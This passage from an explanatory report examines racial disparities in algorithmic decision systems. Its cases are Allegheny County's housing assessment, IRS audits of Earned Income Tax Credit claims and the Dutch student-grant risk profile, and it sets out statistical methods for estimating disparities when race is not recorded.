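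Even in an extreme case, these differences would explain less than half of the actual 3.8-point gap in enrolment. If the county had enrolled only chronically homeless people after the launch, it would have had to enrol 58 per cent of them to reach the actual overall service rate of about 21 per cent. If that 58 per cent rate was the same for both races, the 3.2-point difference in chronic homelessness would have produced an enrolment gap of 0.58 × 3.2, or about 1.8 points. Disability adds nothing to this, because the share of people who had a disability but were not chronically homeless was almost the same in both groups (55.3 per cent of white clients and 55.6 per cent of Black clients). Veteran status would have favoured Black clients.

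Cheng and colleagues' own test supports the same conclusion. Among the 6,143 assessments in which staff had used no second questionnaire, they compared Black and white clients with the same AHA score in the same period. The coefficient for Black clients was −0.19, so their odds of enrolling were about 17 per cent lower. After accounting for demographics and eligibility, the coefficient was −0.15, or about 14 per cent lower odds. At face value, these factors explain about a fifth of the difference.

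That fifth is a rough figure. The change in the coefficient is smaller than its margin of error, and coefficients in this type of regression tend to grow when strong predictors are added, which could hide some of what eligibility explains. About 70 per cent of the assessments were also done before the launch, while staff still ranked people by VI-SPDAT scores. The regression does not include those scores, so the old questionnaire could account for much of the remaining −0.15.

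### Who gets a second score

After the launch, much of the gap came from clients who took the Alt-AHA, the short questionnaire for people with thin records. The designers had expected staff to need it in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, but staff used it for 18 per cent of single adults, or 399 people. They gave it to 24.5 per cent of white clients and 11.8 per cent of Black clients.

Most of this difference seems to come from the state of the records. The county's data quality indicator for single clients shows whether their identification number has existed for at least 90 days. After the launch, 91% of single Black clients and 82% of single white clients met that threshold. Staff also often cited low use of services as a reason for giving white clients the questionnaire. The county does not require the questionnaire for that reason alone, so staff discretion may also have played a part.

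Because the higher of the two scores counts, a second score helps people most when it is unrelated to the first, and makes no difference when the two always agree. If each score were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, people with one score would average 5.5, and 10 per cent of them would get a 10. People with two unrelated scores would average 7.15, and 19 per cent of them would get a 10. They would score higher because they had two draws, even though they were in no greater danger.

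In Allegheny County, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). In the imaginary example, a second score adds 1.65 points on average. If 24.5 per cent of white clients and 11.8 per cent of Black clients receive those points, the white average rises by 0.21 points more than the Black average. This difference is more than twice the effect of the eligibility criteria on the score. Given how much scores affected enrolment, it would add roughly 1 percentage point to the racial gap.

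The real advantage was probably larger, because clients with very low AHA scores usually got higher ones on the questionnaire. White clients also gained from it more often. The Alt-AHA score was higher than the AHA score for about 84 per cent of white clients who took the questionnaire and 68 per cent of Black clients. The near-zero correlation with AHA scores does not prove that the questionnaire is poor, because a better measure of risk should disagree with an AHA score that is low only because the county has no records on the person.

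The interview questions may themselves contribute to the racial gap. The designers built the Alt-AHA from the VI-SPDAT, after removing 39 questions that staff disliked asking or found repetitive, and trained it to predict the same three labels as the AHA. Black clients averaged 5.1 on it and white clients 6.1, a difference too large to be chance given the spread of the scores. The old gap may therefore have persisted where the county still relied on an interview, although the Black and white clients who took the Alt-AHA may also have differed in actual risk.

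Enrolment differed even more. In the Alt-AHA group, 30.0 per cent of white clients enrolled, compared with 15.4 per cent of Black clients. The published figures imply rates of about 21 or 22 per cent for white clients and 20 per cent for Black clients among everyone else. Cheng and colleagues found no significant gap in that larger group, but it was still too small to rule out a gap of 3 percentage points, the same as before the launch.

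The higher-score rule cannot explain the whole difference within the Alt-AHA group, because Black clients there had lower odds of enrolling than white clients with the same final score. After also adjusting for data quality, demographics, eligibility and time, their estimated odds were still about half those of white clients. That estimate was no longer statistically significant, mainly because it had become less precise rather than because the difference had shrunk. Eligibility therefore does not clearly explain the gap here either. The gap could come from a later step, such as staff trying to reach clients, but the study did not test this.

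The group had only about 135 Black and 264 white clients, so a few dozen enrolments could change the result. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. According to the text, the Alt-AHA score was the one that counted for 370 people, but the percentages by race imply about 314.

### Missing records that look like zeros

The AHA treats a missing health record as a zero, which Castillo and colleagues warned could hide an impairment. A man whose employer's insurance paid for his hospital stays looks the same as a man who has never been in hospital. In *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) studied what happens when these gaps affect one group more than another. The gaps are harder to correct than ordinary missing data because the file doesn't show which zeros are real.

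Suppose 50 of 100 people have had a hospital stay, which raises their risk of some harm from 20 to 40 per cent. If the records miss 20 of those stays, the 70 people with no recorded stay include 20 who have been in hospital, and the group's average risk is 25.7 per cent. A model trained on these records will treat a recorded stay as adding 14.3 percentage points of risk instead of 20. It will also give the 20 people with missing stays a risk of 25.7 per cent instead of 40.

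Restoring the correct weight of 20 points would not help them, because they would still have a zero on file and the model would now put their risk at 20 per cent, even further from the truth. Akpinar and colleagues similarly found in experiments that a model with the true weights could produce less fair results than one trained on the faulty data.

They found that under-reporting usually widened the gap between groups' selection rates in real data, though in theory it can also narrow it. They mainly considered decisions that people want to avoid, such as child welfare investigations, where families who rely on public services face more scrutiny because the government holds more records about them. For housing, the same imbalance helps people with fuller records. Since Black clients in Allegheny County had better data on average, the AHA may understate the risk of more white clients than Black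 clients, which could partly explain why Black clients score higher.

In that case, the Alt-AHA is a reasonable correction that happens to benefit white clients more often. Cheng and colleagues looked at enrolment, not later harm, so it is unknown whether the tool corrects too much.

The data quality indicator also detects only one kind of gap. Someone with a ten-year-old identification number passes the test even if private insurance paid for all their care or they received it all in another county. Private insurance should be a minor problem, because more than 90 per cent of people in the county's homelessness system had Medicaid or no insurance. Care received elsewhere could be a bigger problem, although staff must use the Alt-AHA for people who have not lived consistently in the county.

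### The 2025 update

The county has since retrained the AHA on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), homelessness now makes up half of the score, and each of the three original labels makes up a sixth. A person counts as homeless if they stay in a shelter or have contact with a street outreach team in the 12 months after the assessment, so someone who sleeps in a car and avoids outreach workers isn't counted.

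The old version ranked people by their risk of future homelessness barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.54. The new one reaches 0.68. Its homelessness model has an AUC of 0.71, about the same as the models the designers rejected in 2020, so better accuracy was not the reason for the change of mind. The county now cites evidence that supportive housing and rapid rehousing effectively eliminate the risk of future homelessness, so people at high risk have the most to gain. The new version identifies people at risk of death about as well as the old one. Of those who score 8 or more, 4.4 per cent died, compared with 4.5 per cent under the old version.

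The county has also questioned the federal priority criteria. Allegheny County DHS's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* estimates that housing the people who a separate model predicts will stay longest in shelters would prevent 120 per cent more shelter days than following those criteria. This is a reason to rely less on chronic homelessness, which measures how long someone has already been homeless. The county has not estimated how such a change would affect the racial gap.

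The AHA's success in directing housing complicated retraining. If people with long hospital records get housing and then stay well, a model trained on the results could learn to associate long hospital records with good outcomes. The county therefore trained the new version only on people who had not been given housing. Since these people differ from the ones at the top of the list, the county gave extra weight to those who most resembled the people it had housed.

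In the standard form of this method, called inverse propensity weighting, a person who missed out on housing despite an estimated chance p of getting it counts 1/(1 − p) times. Someone with an 80 per cent chance counts as five people, and someone with a 10 per cent chance counts as 1.1. The county estimated these chances from the year, the scores, chronic homelessness, priority status and the caseworker involved. The method assumes that nothing else affects both whether people get housing and what happens to them later. Race is not on the list, so an unexplained racial difference in enrolment, like the one Cheng and colleagues found, could still distort the training data.

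The update barely changed the racial make-up of the people most likely to get housing, who are single people with a score of 10 and families with a score of 7 or more.

| | Black, old version | Black, new version | White, old version | White, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single people scoring 10 | 52% | 53% | 45% | 46% |
| Families scoring 7–10 | 58% | 56% | 40% | 43% |

The new label had a larger effect on gender, cutting women's share of the single people who scored 10 from 30 to 23 per cent. Allegheny County DHS's website gives different racial figures for people scoring 10, with the Black share rising from 46 to 50 per cent and the white share from 48 to 49 per cent. The county does not explain the discrepancy.

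The county's account of the update concludes that it does not substantially shift resources, but the figures cover scores, not enrolment. Between 2020 and 2022, there was a 3.8-point racial gap in enrolment even though scores were similar. The account has no newer service rates by race, so it does not show whether that gap has closed.

The AHA may also no longer be race-blind. The designers of the 2020 version ruled out race as a feature, but the county's candidate features for the new version include 30 demographic ones, covering "age, sex, race, ethnicity, education and year of birth". From the candidates, the lasso kept 26 for the mental health model, 25 for emergency visits, 27 for jail and 29 for homelessness.

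The county does not name the features it kept. If race and ethnicity each account for at least one of the 30, the homelessness model must use at least one of them, because it dropped only one demographic feature. The other three models dropped between three and five, so they could have excluded both. The list may also describe the data available to the county rather than what it offered to the models. It is therefore unclear whether the version now in use considers race, and whether that would raise or lower anyone's score.

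## How can a racial disparity be found when race was never recorded?

Allegheny County records its clients' race, so researchers could compare Black and white clients directly. Many agencies and firms do not. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race. American law often bars lenders from collecting it, and European privacy law restricts records of ethnicity. These limits make deliberate discrimination harder, but they also make it harder to notice when a race-blind rule affects one group more than another.

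When race was not recorded, auditors have tried to find disparities by estimating each person's race, asking a statistics office for the make-up of whole groups, or searching for groups with unusual results and then working out who is in them. Researchers estimated race to study American tax audits, and used group totals and an automated search to study checks on student grants in the Netherlands.

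### From estimated race to an estimated disparity

BISG and BIFSG use a person's name and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each race. The auditor must then combine these probabilities with the outcomes. One way is to assign each person their most likely race, called thresholding, so someone with a 61 per cent chance of being Black counts as Black. Another is weighting, which gives the same person a weight of 0.61 in the Black group and 0.39 in the non-Black group.

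Both methods can give the wrong disparity even if every probability is correct. Suppose Northside and Southside are neighbourhoods of equal size, and 80 per cent of residents are Black in Northside and 20 per cent in Southside. The tax agency audits 2.6 per cent of people in Northside and 1.4 per cent in Southside, and the auditor knows nothing else about them.

Thresholding treats everyone in Northside as Black and everyone in Southside as non-Black, so it gives a gap of 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2 percentage points. Weighting gives Black people an audit rate of 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 2.36 per cent and non-Black people a rate of 1.64 per cent, a gap of 0.72 points. The true gap depends on why the neighbourhoods differ, and at least two explanations fit the auditor's figures perfectly:

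| Explanation | Black, Northside | Non-Black, Northside | Black, Southside | Non-Black, Southside | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates differ by race but not by neighbourhood | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.00 points |
| Rates differ by neighbourhood but not by race | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.72 points |

Under the first explanation, thresholding understates the gap by 40 per cent and weighting understates it by 64 per cent. Under the second, weighting is exactly correct and thresholding overstates the gap by two-thirds. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues note in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2024) that the error from thresholding has no consistent direction, which makes it hard to correct.

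The error from weighting is easier to predict. Let Y be 1 if the agency audits a person and 0 if not, B be 1 if the person is Black and 0 if not, and b be the estimated probability that the person is Black. With a large enough sample,

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

The covariance measures whether Black people face more audits than non-Black people with the same estimated probability, and E denotes its average over everyone. Weighting understates the excess audit rate of Black people if they do face more, and overstates it if they face fewer. Weighting is accurate when race has no further link with the outcome once name and address are known, for example if an official decides on applications knowing only the applicants' names and addresses. McCartan and colleagues think this is rarely plausible, because race affects people's lives in many ways that a name and an address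 do not capture.

A third method, the linear estimator, fits a straight line that relates the audit rate to the estimated probability of being Black. The slope of the line is the estimated gap. In the example, the audit rate rises by 1.2 points as the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the slope is 1.2 / 0.6 = 2.0 points. That is correct under the first explanation and nearly three times too large under the second. In general,

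linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

Estimating race from names and addresses exaggerates the racial gap in audit rates if, among people of the same race, the agency more often audits those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black. This could happen if poorer people of any race tend to live in neighbourhoods with more Black residents and the agency audits poorer people more often.

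When both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate of the gap is too small and the linear estimate is too large, so the true gap lies between them. When both are negative, the true gap still lies between them, but the weighted estimate is the larger one. When the covariances have opposite signs, the estimates are either both too small or both too large, so the true gap lies outside their range. An auditor therefore needs some evidence about the two signs before treating the estimates as bounds.

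### Who the IRS audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, applied these bounds to about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited 780,627 in its ordinary work. They used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They checked the signs of the covariances using about 2.5 million taxpayers whom Treasury economists had matched to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both covariances were positive, and results were similar in six other states.

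The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. On these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. Results for four other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

This conclusion required the evidence from voter records. An older method bounds the disparity without assuming anything about the covariances, but for these data the bounds were so wide that Black taxpayers could have faced either more or fewer audits than others. Elzayn and colleagues also cite a 2024 working paper that independently confirmed the disparity among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

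Much of the gap involved the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers with low and moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays claimants any amount that exceeds the tax they owe. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than most other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. If that fully explained the gap, it would mostly disappear among EITC claimants.

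The racial gap in audit rates was larger among EITC claimants, at 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points, than among other taxpayers, at 0.10 to 0.18 points. According to Time, Black taxpayers made 21 per cent of EITC claims but faced 43 per cent of EITC audits. In Elzayn and colleagues' main breakdown, racial differences in audit rates among claimants accounted for 70 to 73 per cent of the total disparity, and Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming accounted for only 20 or 21 per cent. Other reasonable breakdowns put the first share between 32 and 83 per cent.

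The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents. In that group, the audit rate for Black men was more than 4 percentage points higher than for other men. Almost all of the overall disparity came from audits by mail, which are cheap for the IRS but can be hard on poor families. The agency usually holds the refund until the audit ends, and generally rejects the claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time.

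### What the audits were looking for

The IRS used a computer system called the Dependent Database to select about three-quarters of the EITC returns it audited, with no manual review at the selection stage. Race was not an input. The system was meant to find people who had claimed refundable credits they did not qualify for, which is only one way to underpay tax.

To test how much this purpose mattered, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what audits would have found on returns the IRS never chose. They used research audits, in which the IRS picks returns at random and checks nearly every line. From the 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, they took the returns that claimed the EITC, ranked them in four ways, and simulated auditing the top 1.45 per cent of each ranking, the actual audit rate for claimants. Two of the rankings used the errors that the research audits had found, which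 no agency could know in advance. The other two used a random forest's predictions of those errors.

| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black | Average underpayment per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
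| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The racial estimates in the table use weighting. The model that predicted credit overclaims came close to reproducing the real disparity, although the researchers could not publish the details of the IRS's own system. The choice of target mattered more than any flaw in the inputs. With similar data and the same type of model, changing the target moved the gap from 1.75 points in one direction to 1.26 points in the other. Perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits would have reduced the gap only from 1.75 to 1.08 points.

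The target matters because Black and non-Black claimants tend to make different errors. Claimants must be related to the child they claim and live with that child for more than half the year. A man who helps support his unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child. Research audits disallowed at least one dependent on an estimated 26.6 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 16.3 per cent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues did not study the reasons but suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute.

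The largest underpayments come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the EITC. These owners are disproportionately non-Black. About 2.0 per cent of non-Black claimants were among the top tenth of people who underreported business income, compared with 1.0 per cent of Black claimants. An audit of a dependent can recover no more than the credits claimed for that dependent, but an audit of hidden income has no such limit. A system designed to find only overclaimed credits will therefore rank many of the biggest underpayers too low.

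As with the health care algorithm, the label determined who ranked highest. But that algorithm used cost as a stand-in for health, while the IRS actually wanted to find overclaimed credits. Its heavy auditing of EITC claims dates from a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding and the Clinton administration agreed to stricter enforcement. According to Elzayn and colleagues, Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other underpayment.

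Overclaiming still does not explain the whole disparity, because Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants who had overclaimed similar amounts. Missing data may be one reason. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming them, and these records lack the father's identity more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. A missing record can make a parent's honest claim look suspicious, whereas in Allegheny County, thin records led to a second assessment that could only help people.

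The IRS's measure of success could also steer audits towards Black taxpayers. The agency tries to minimise its "no-change rate", the share of audits that lead to no correction. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that an audit counts as a success if the taxpayer fails to reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others. Since the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up choosing people who do not answer letters and recording them as having broken the rules.

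### What a different target would cost

An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. Selecting returns for total underpayment instead of credit overclaims would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3 to 93 per cent. The average cost per audit would therefore rise roughly tenfold, from about $33 to $345.

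The extra revenue would be much larger than the extra cost. In the simulations, returns chosen for predicted total underpayment had about $4,200 more in unpaid tax than returns chosen for predicted credit overclaims. This was still true when the researchers used staff hours from the far more thorough research audits. But an agency with a fixed number of trained examiners would have to do fewer audits to make the switch. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff.

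As a cheaper compromise, the IRS could keep the current share of audits for business owners and choose returns by total underpayment within each category. In the simulations, this led to more audits of Black claimants than a complete switch would, but fewer than the existing system. It would also reduce the reversal in the table, where non-Black claimants face nearly four times as many audits as Black claimants. Whether that reversal would be fair depends on whether the IRS should concentrate on the largest sums or treat everyone who breaks the rules alike.

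### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, the IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings, which its own research had confirmed. It promised far fewer audits by mail of refundable credits. It had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it planned to test two other ways of choosing EITC returns to audit.

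The IRS did cut these audits. The responsible division started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal 2024, 53 per cent fewer than the 183,607 of the year before, while its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107. These figures come from *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration.

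Fewer audits narrow the gap in percentage points even if the method of selection stays the same, but only a change in selection could alter the ratio between the two groups' audit rates. If the 2014 rates for Black and non-Black claimants both fell by 53 per cent, to 1.41 and 0.49 per cent, the gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.92 points, but Black claimants would still be audited at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants.

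The IRS has also changed how it selects returns, largely replacing the old scoring model with a new one in 2024. Of two pilots, one uses machine learning to find errors in credit claims, which is the same target as before. The other looks for inflated business expenses on returns that claim the credits, which is closer to what Elzayn and colleagues recommend. The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers. This worked well for mothers, but many fathers' numbers are still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones. According to a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), the IRS was trying to fill this gap with information from health care tax forms.

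When TIGTA reported in May 2025, the IRS had made a preliminary estimate of the new model's racial disparities but would not release it until most of the audits had closed. The IRS had no target for reducing the disparities. Its officials said that people with similar levels of non-compliance should face a similar risk of audit, but TIGTA could not tell how they would measure non-compliance by race. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fall overwhelmingly on people with the highest and lowest incomes.

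### Using surnames to narrow the range

A range of 2.9 to 4.7 for the ratio shows that a disparity exists, but it is too wide to show whether a reform has reduced the disparity by a quarter. McCartan and colleagues developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which gives a single estimate instead of a range. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics.

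Suppose in one neighbourhood, 70 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black, compared with 10 per cent of those with another surname. The IRS audits 2.4 per cent of the first group and 1.2 per cent of the second. If the surname itself doesn't affect audits, the 60-point difference in the share who are Black must account for the 1.2-point difference in audit rates. The gap between Black and non-Black residents is then 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 points. BIRDiE also compares people in the same area. The linear estimator makes a similar comparison but mixes people from different neighbourhoods, so its estimate of the racial gap can include the effect of living in a poor area.

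The method combines thousands of surnames. It can start with a rough estimate of the outcome rate for each race and use it to update each person's race probabilities. For example, if Black people in an area face more audits, learning that the IRS audited someone there raises the probability that the person is Black. The method then recalculates the outcome rates from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

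The researchers tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. Weighting estimated the difference at only 24.1 points, while BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5, reducing the error by 80 per cent. The researchers also applied BIRDiE to tax data and found that Black and Hispanic taxpayers were much less likely than white and Asian taxpayers to claim the mortgage interest deduction, a gap that differences in home ownership could not fully explain.

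BIRDiE can fail if decision-makers discriminate by name, because surname then affects the outcome directly. It can also fail if a racial category is so broad that surname is linked with the outcome within it. For example, an Asian American called Gupta is likely to have a higher income than Asian Americans in general. McCartan and colleagues offer a correction that uses data on which names are common in which ethnic groups.

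Researchers can also adapt the race probabilities to the decision under study. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, call the result a contextual proxy. Ordinary BISG uses the racial make-up of everyone in an area. Their version, cBISG, estimates the racial make-up of the people there who had a particular outcome, such as getting a loan, and then combines it with surnames as BISG does.

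Suppose the census counts 600 white and 400 Black residents in an area, and a lender knows the race of 20 local borrowers, of whom 16 are white and 4 are Black. The method multiplies the census counts by a small chosen factor so that they do not overwhelm the sample. With a factor of 0.02, they become 12 and 8. Adding the sample gives 28 and 12, so the estimated Black share of borrowers is 30 per cent, between the 40 per cent in the census and the 20 per cent in the sample. In an area with no sampled borrowers, the method uses the census share alone.

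A second version feeds BISG's probabilities, the outcome and other facts into a machine learning model. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that both versions estimated disparities better than existing methods on home loan and voter data. Both need data on some people whose race is known, which many auditors lack. A lender could use a sample from elsewhere, but if it comes from a lender that treats its applicants differently, the adjustment could make the estimate worse.

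### Group totals and the Dutch student grants

An auditor can measure a racial disparity without guessing anyone's race if a statistics office can count the members of each group. This is how the Netherlands measured the effect of a risk profile that its Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used from 2012 to 2023. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the case.

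Dutch students could get a larger grant if they lived away from their parents, and some falsely claimed that they did. DUO scored students to decide whose address to check. The profile was a set of fixed rules, with no machine learning, based on type of education, age and the distance between the student's address and the parents':

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

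The education factor ran from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students on the lowest vocational courses. Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got more points. The adjustment added up to 30 points for some students, depending on their age when they moved out and how official records listed it. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Without the adjustment, students aged 19 or 20 got these scores:

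| Distance from parents | Lowest vocational level | Higher professional education | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 km | 102 | 85 | 68 |
| 5–10 km | 78 | 65 | 52 |
| 20–50 km | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The profile classified a vocational student living 5 to 10 kilometres from their parents as high risk, but not a university student of the same age living at the same distance. Holstege and colleagues write that the profile lacked justification, though an official might understandably suspect a student who lives very close to their parents. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely than others to be in vocational education and to live within 10 kilometres of their parents, so two of the three features, type of education and distance, were proxies for origin.

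After people raised concerns about bias, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for the origins of grant recipients in five separate years between 2014 and 2022. The office counted students as having a non-European background if they or at least one parent was born outside Europe. To protect privacy, it released only group totals, rounded to the nearest 10, and withheld results for groups of fewer than 10 people. For 2014, the totals covered 248,650 students, grouped by education, age and distance.

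These totals are unusually well suited to checking the scores. Apart from the adjustment, every student with the same education, age band and distance band got the same score, whatever their origin. Origin and score therefore cannot vary together within such a group, which is the condition under which weighting is accurate. An auditor can multiply each group's size by its share of students with a non-European background, then add up the results for the groups that scored 60 or more. The total is almost exactly the number of these students who scored 60 or more, and the auditor learns nothing about any individual.

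The same reasoning does not extend to the investigations, because DUO's staff chose whom to investigate by hand, following instructions based on the risk categories. Staff could treat two students with identical scores differently, and totals by education, age and distance would not show whether origin influenced the choice. Of the 298,882 students in the 2014 and 2019 data, only 3,179 have a recorded result from a manual review, so most students whom DUO labelled high risk have no recorded finding.

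The profile scored more than 350,000 students, and its unequal effects went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024, the education minister apologised on the government's behalf for indirect discrimination, the rough European equivalent of disparate impact, and announced €61 million in compensation. The chair of the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned that discriminatory rule-based algorithms were "around every corner" in the government's executive agencies.

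### Searching for unusual groups

Statistics offices cannot always help, so Holstege and colleagues used the DUO profile to test a method that needs no data on race or origin. The method groups people with similar features into clusters and identifies clusters with an unusual result. The user chooses the result, which could be an error rate if the true outcomes are known. The true outcomes were mostly unknown for DUO, so the researchers used the share of students labelled high risk.

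The program starts with everyone in one cluster. At each step, it takes the cluster where the chosen result varies most and splits it in two, so that students with the same education, age band and distance band tend to stay together. It keeps the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has an average result as high as the original cluster's. It stops when no acceptable split remains.

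A search like this will find some differences by chance, because it looks for the groups that stand out most. The researchers therefore built the clusters from 80 per cent of the students and tested the differences on the other 20 per cent, requiring stronger evidence when they tested several clusters. For 2014, after excluding 34,050 students with an unknown risk category, the program found three clusters. The researchers used the Statistics Netherlands totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

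| Cluster | Share of students | Labelled high risk | Non-European background (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 26.3% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 57.4% | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational, living near their parents | 16.3% | 50% | 41% |

In the 2019 data, which mainly covered vocational students, the program found two clusters. In the first, DUO had labelled 46 per cent of students as high risk, and an estimated 36 per cent had a non-European background. In the second, the figures were 17 and an estimated 14 per cent. In both years, the cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest share of students with a non-European background.

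The scoring table gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents. The program built its clusters from the same three features that the profile used to calculate the scores, so it was bound to find that these students scored high. The tiny p-values confirm only that the profile followed its scoring rules. The new finding was the link with migration background, which came from Statistics Netherlands' totals. Without those totals, an auditor could only have suspected from general knowledge that the cluster contained many students from migrant families.

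The clusters are also a poor substitute for the groups themselves. According to the table, only about 35 per cent of students with a non-European background were in the high-risk cluster, and about half were in the middle one. If students within each cluster had the same chance of a high-risk label whatever their origin, DUO would have given the label to about 28 per cent of students with a non-European background and 18 per cent of others. This weighted estimate is wrong if origin and risk are still linked within a cluster, which they probably are, since each cluster mixes students who live at different distances from their parents.

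This kind of search can miss a disparity. If a minority is spread evenly across the clusters and officials treat its members worse in each one, no cluster will stand out. A small minority could also be hidden inside a larger cluster, because the researchers considered only minimum cluster sizes of 5,000 or more for the 2014 data. And a cluster may have a high selection rate because more of its members broke the rules. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, who must still find out who is in a cluster and whether there is a good reason for its results.

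## When does a difference in eligibility justify a difference in outcomes?

An auditor looking for a racial disparity can compare everyone in each group or only people with the same eligibility, and the two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. To choose between them, the auditor has to decide whether the eligibility criterion is a good enough reason for one group to get less help, which cannot be decided from statistics alone.

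### Two comparisons that disagree

Suppose 1,000 homeless people from each of two racial groups apply to a housing programme. The programme gives priority to applicants with a documented disability but also accepts some without one.

| | Group A housed | Group B housed |
|---|---|---|
| With documents | 240 of 600 (40%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Without documents | 40 of 400 (10%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |
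| Everyone | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 252 of 1,000 (25.2%) |

Group B does better in both of the first two rows but worse overall, because fewer of its members have the documents that most improve a person's chances. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An unconditional comparison, which includes everyone, puts group B 2.8 percentage points behind. A conditional comparison, which compares people with the same document status, puts it 5 points ahead among people with the documents and 2 points ahead among those without.

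The best-known real case, which concerns sex rather than race, is a 1975 study by Peter Bickel and colleagues of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men. As Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) recount in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, women had applied to more competitive departments. When adjusted for department, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's.

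The adjusted Berkeley figures are evidence against the idea that admissions committees favoured men. They do not show why women applied where they did, or why those departments had so few places for each applicant. The figures could look the same if schools had steered girls away from mathematics, or if the university had given more money to departments that attracted men. The case for adjusting is even weaker in housing, because applicants have no choice over whether a doctor has documented their disability, whereas Berkeley applicants chose their departments.

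### Which variables may explain a gap?

Computer scientists have tried to define when a feature can excuse a disparity. The simplest definition is conditional statistical parity, one of several tests that Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) compare in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*. It requires equal rates among people who share the features an auditor accepts as legitimate. If the auditor accepts documented disability, the condition is

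P(housed | group A, d) = P(housed | group B, d)

where d is whether a person has documents. The programme above fails this test, in group B's favour. If it housed 40 per cent of people with documents and 10 per cent of people without them in both groups, it would pass, even though it would then house 28 per cent of group A and only 22 per cent of group B.

Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders proposed dividing the overall gap into an "explainable" part and a remainder. The explainable part is the gap that would exist if the groups differed only in how many people had documents:

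explainable gap = Σ r(d) × [P(d | group A) − P(d | group B)]

Here r(d) is the average of the two groups' rates, which is 42.5 per cent with documents and 11 per cent without. The explainable gap is therefore 0.425 × 0.2 − 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.063, or 6.3 points in favour of group A. Since the actual gap is only 2.8 points, the remainder is 3.5 points in favour of group B. "Explainable" is only an arithmetical term here, so an auditor could put ZIP code into the same formula and count the effects of redlining as explainable.

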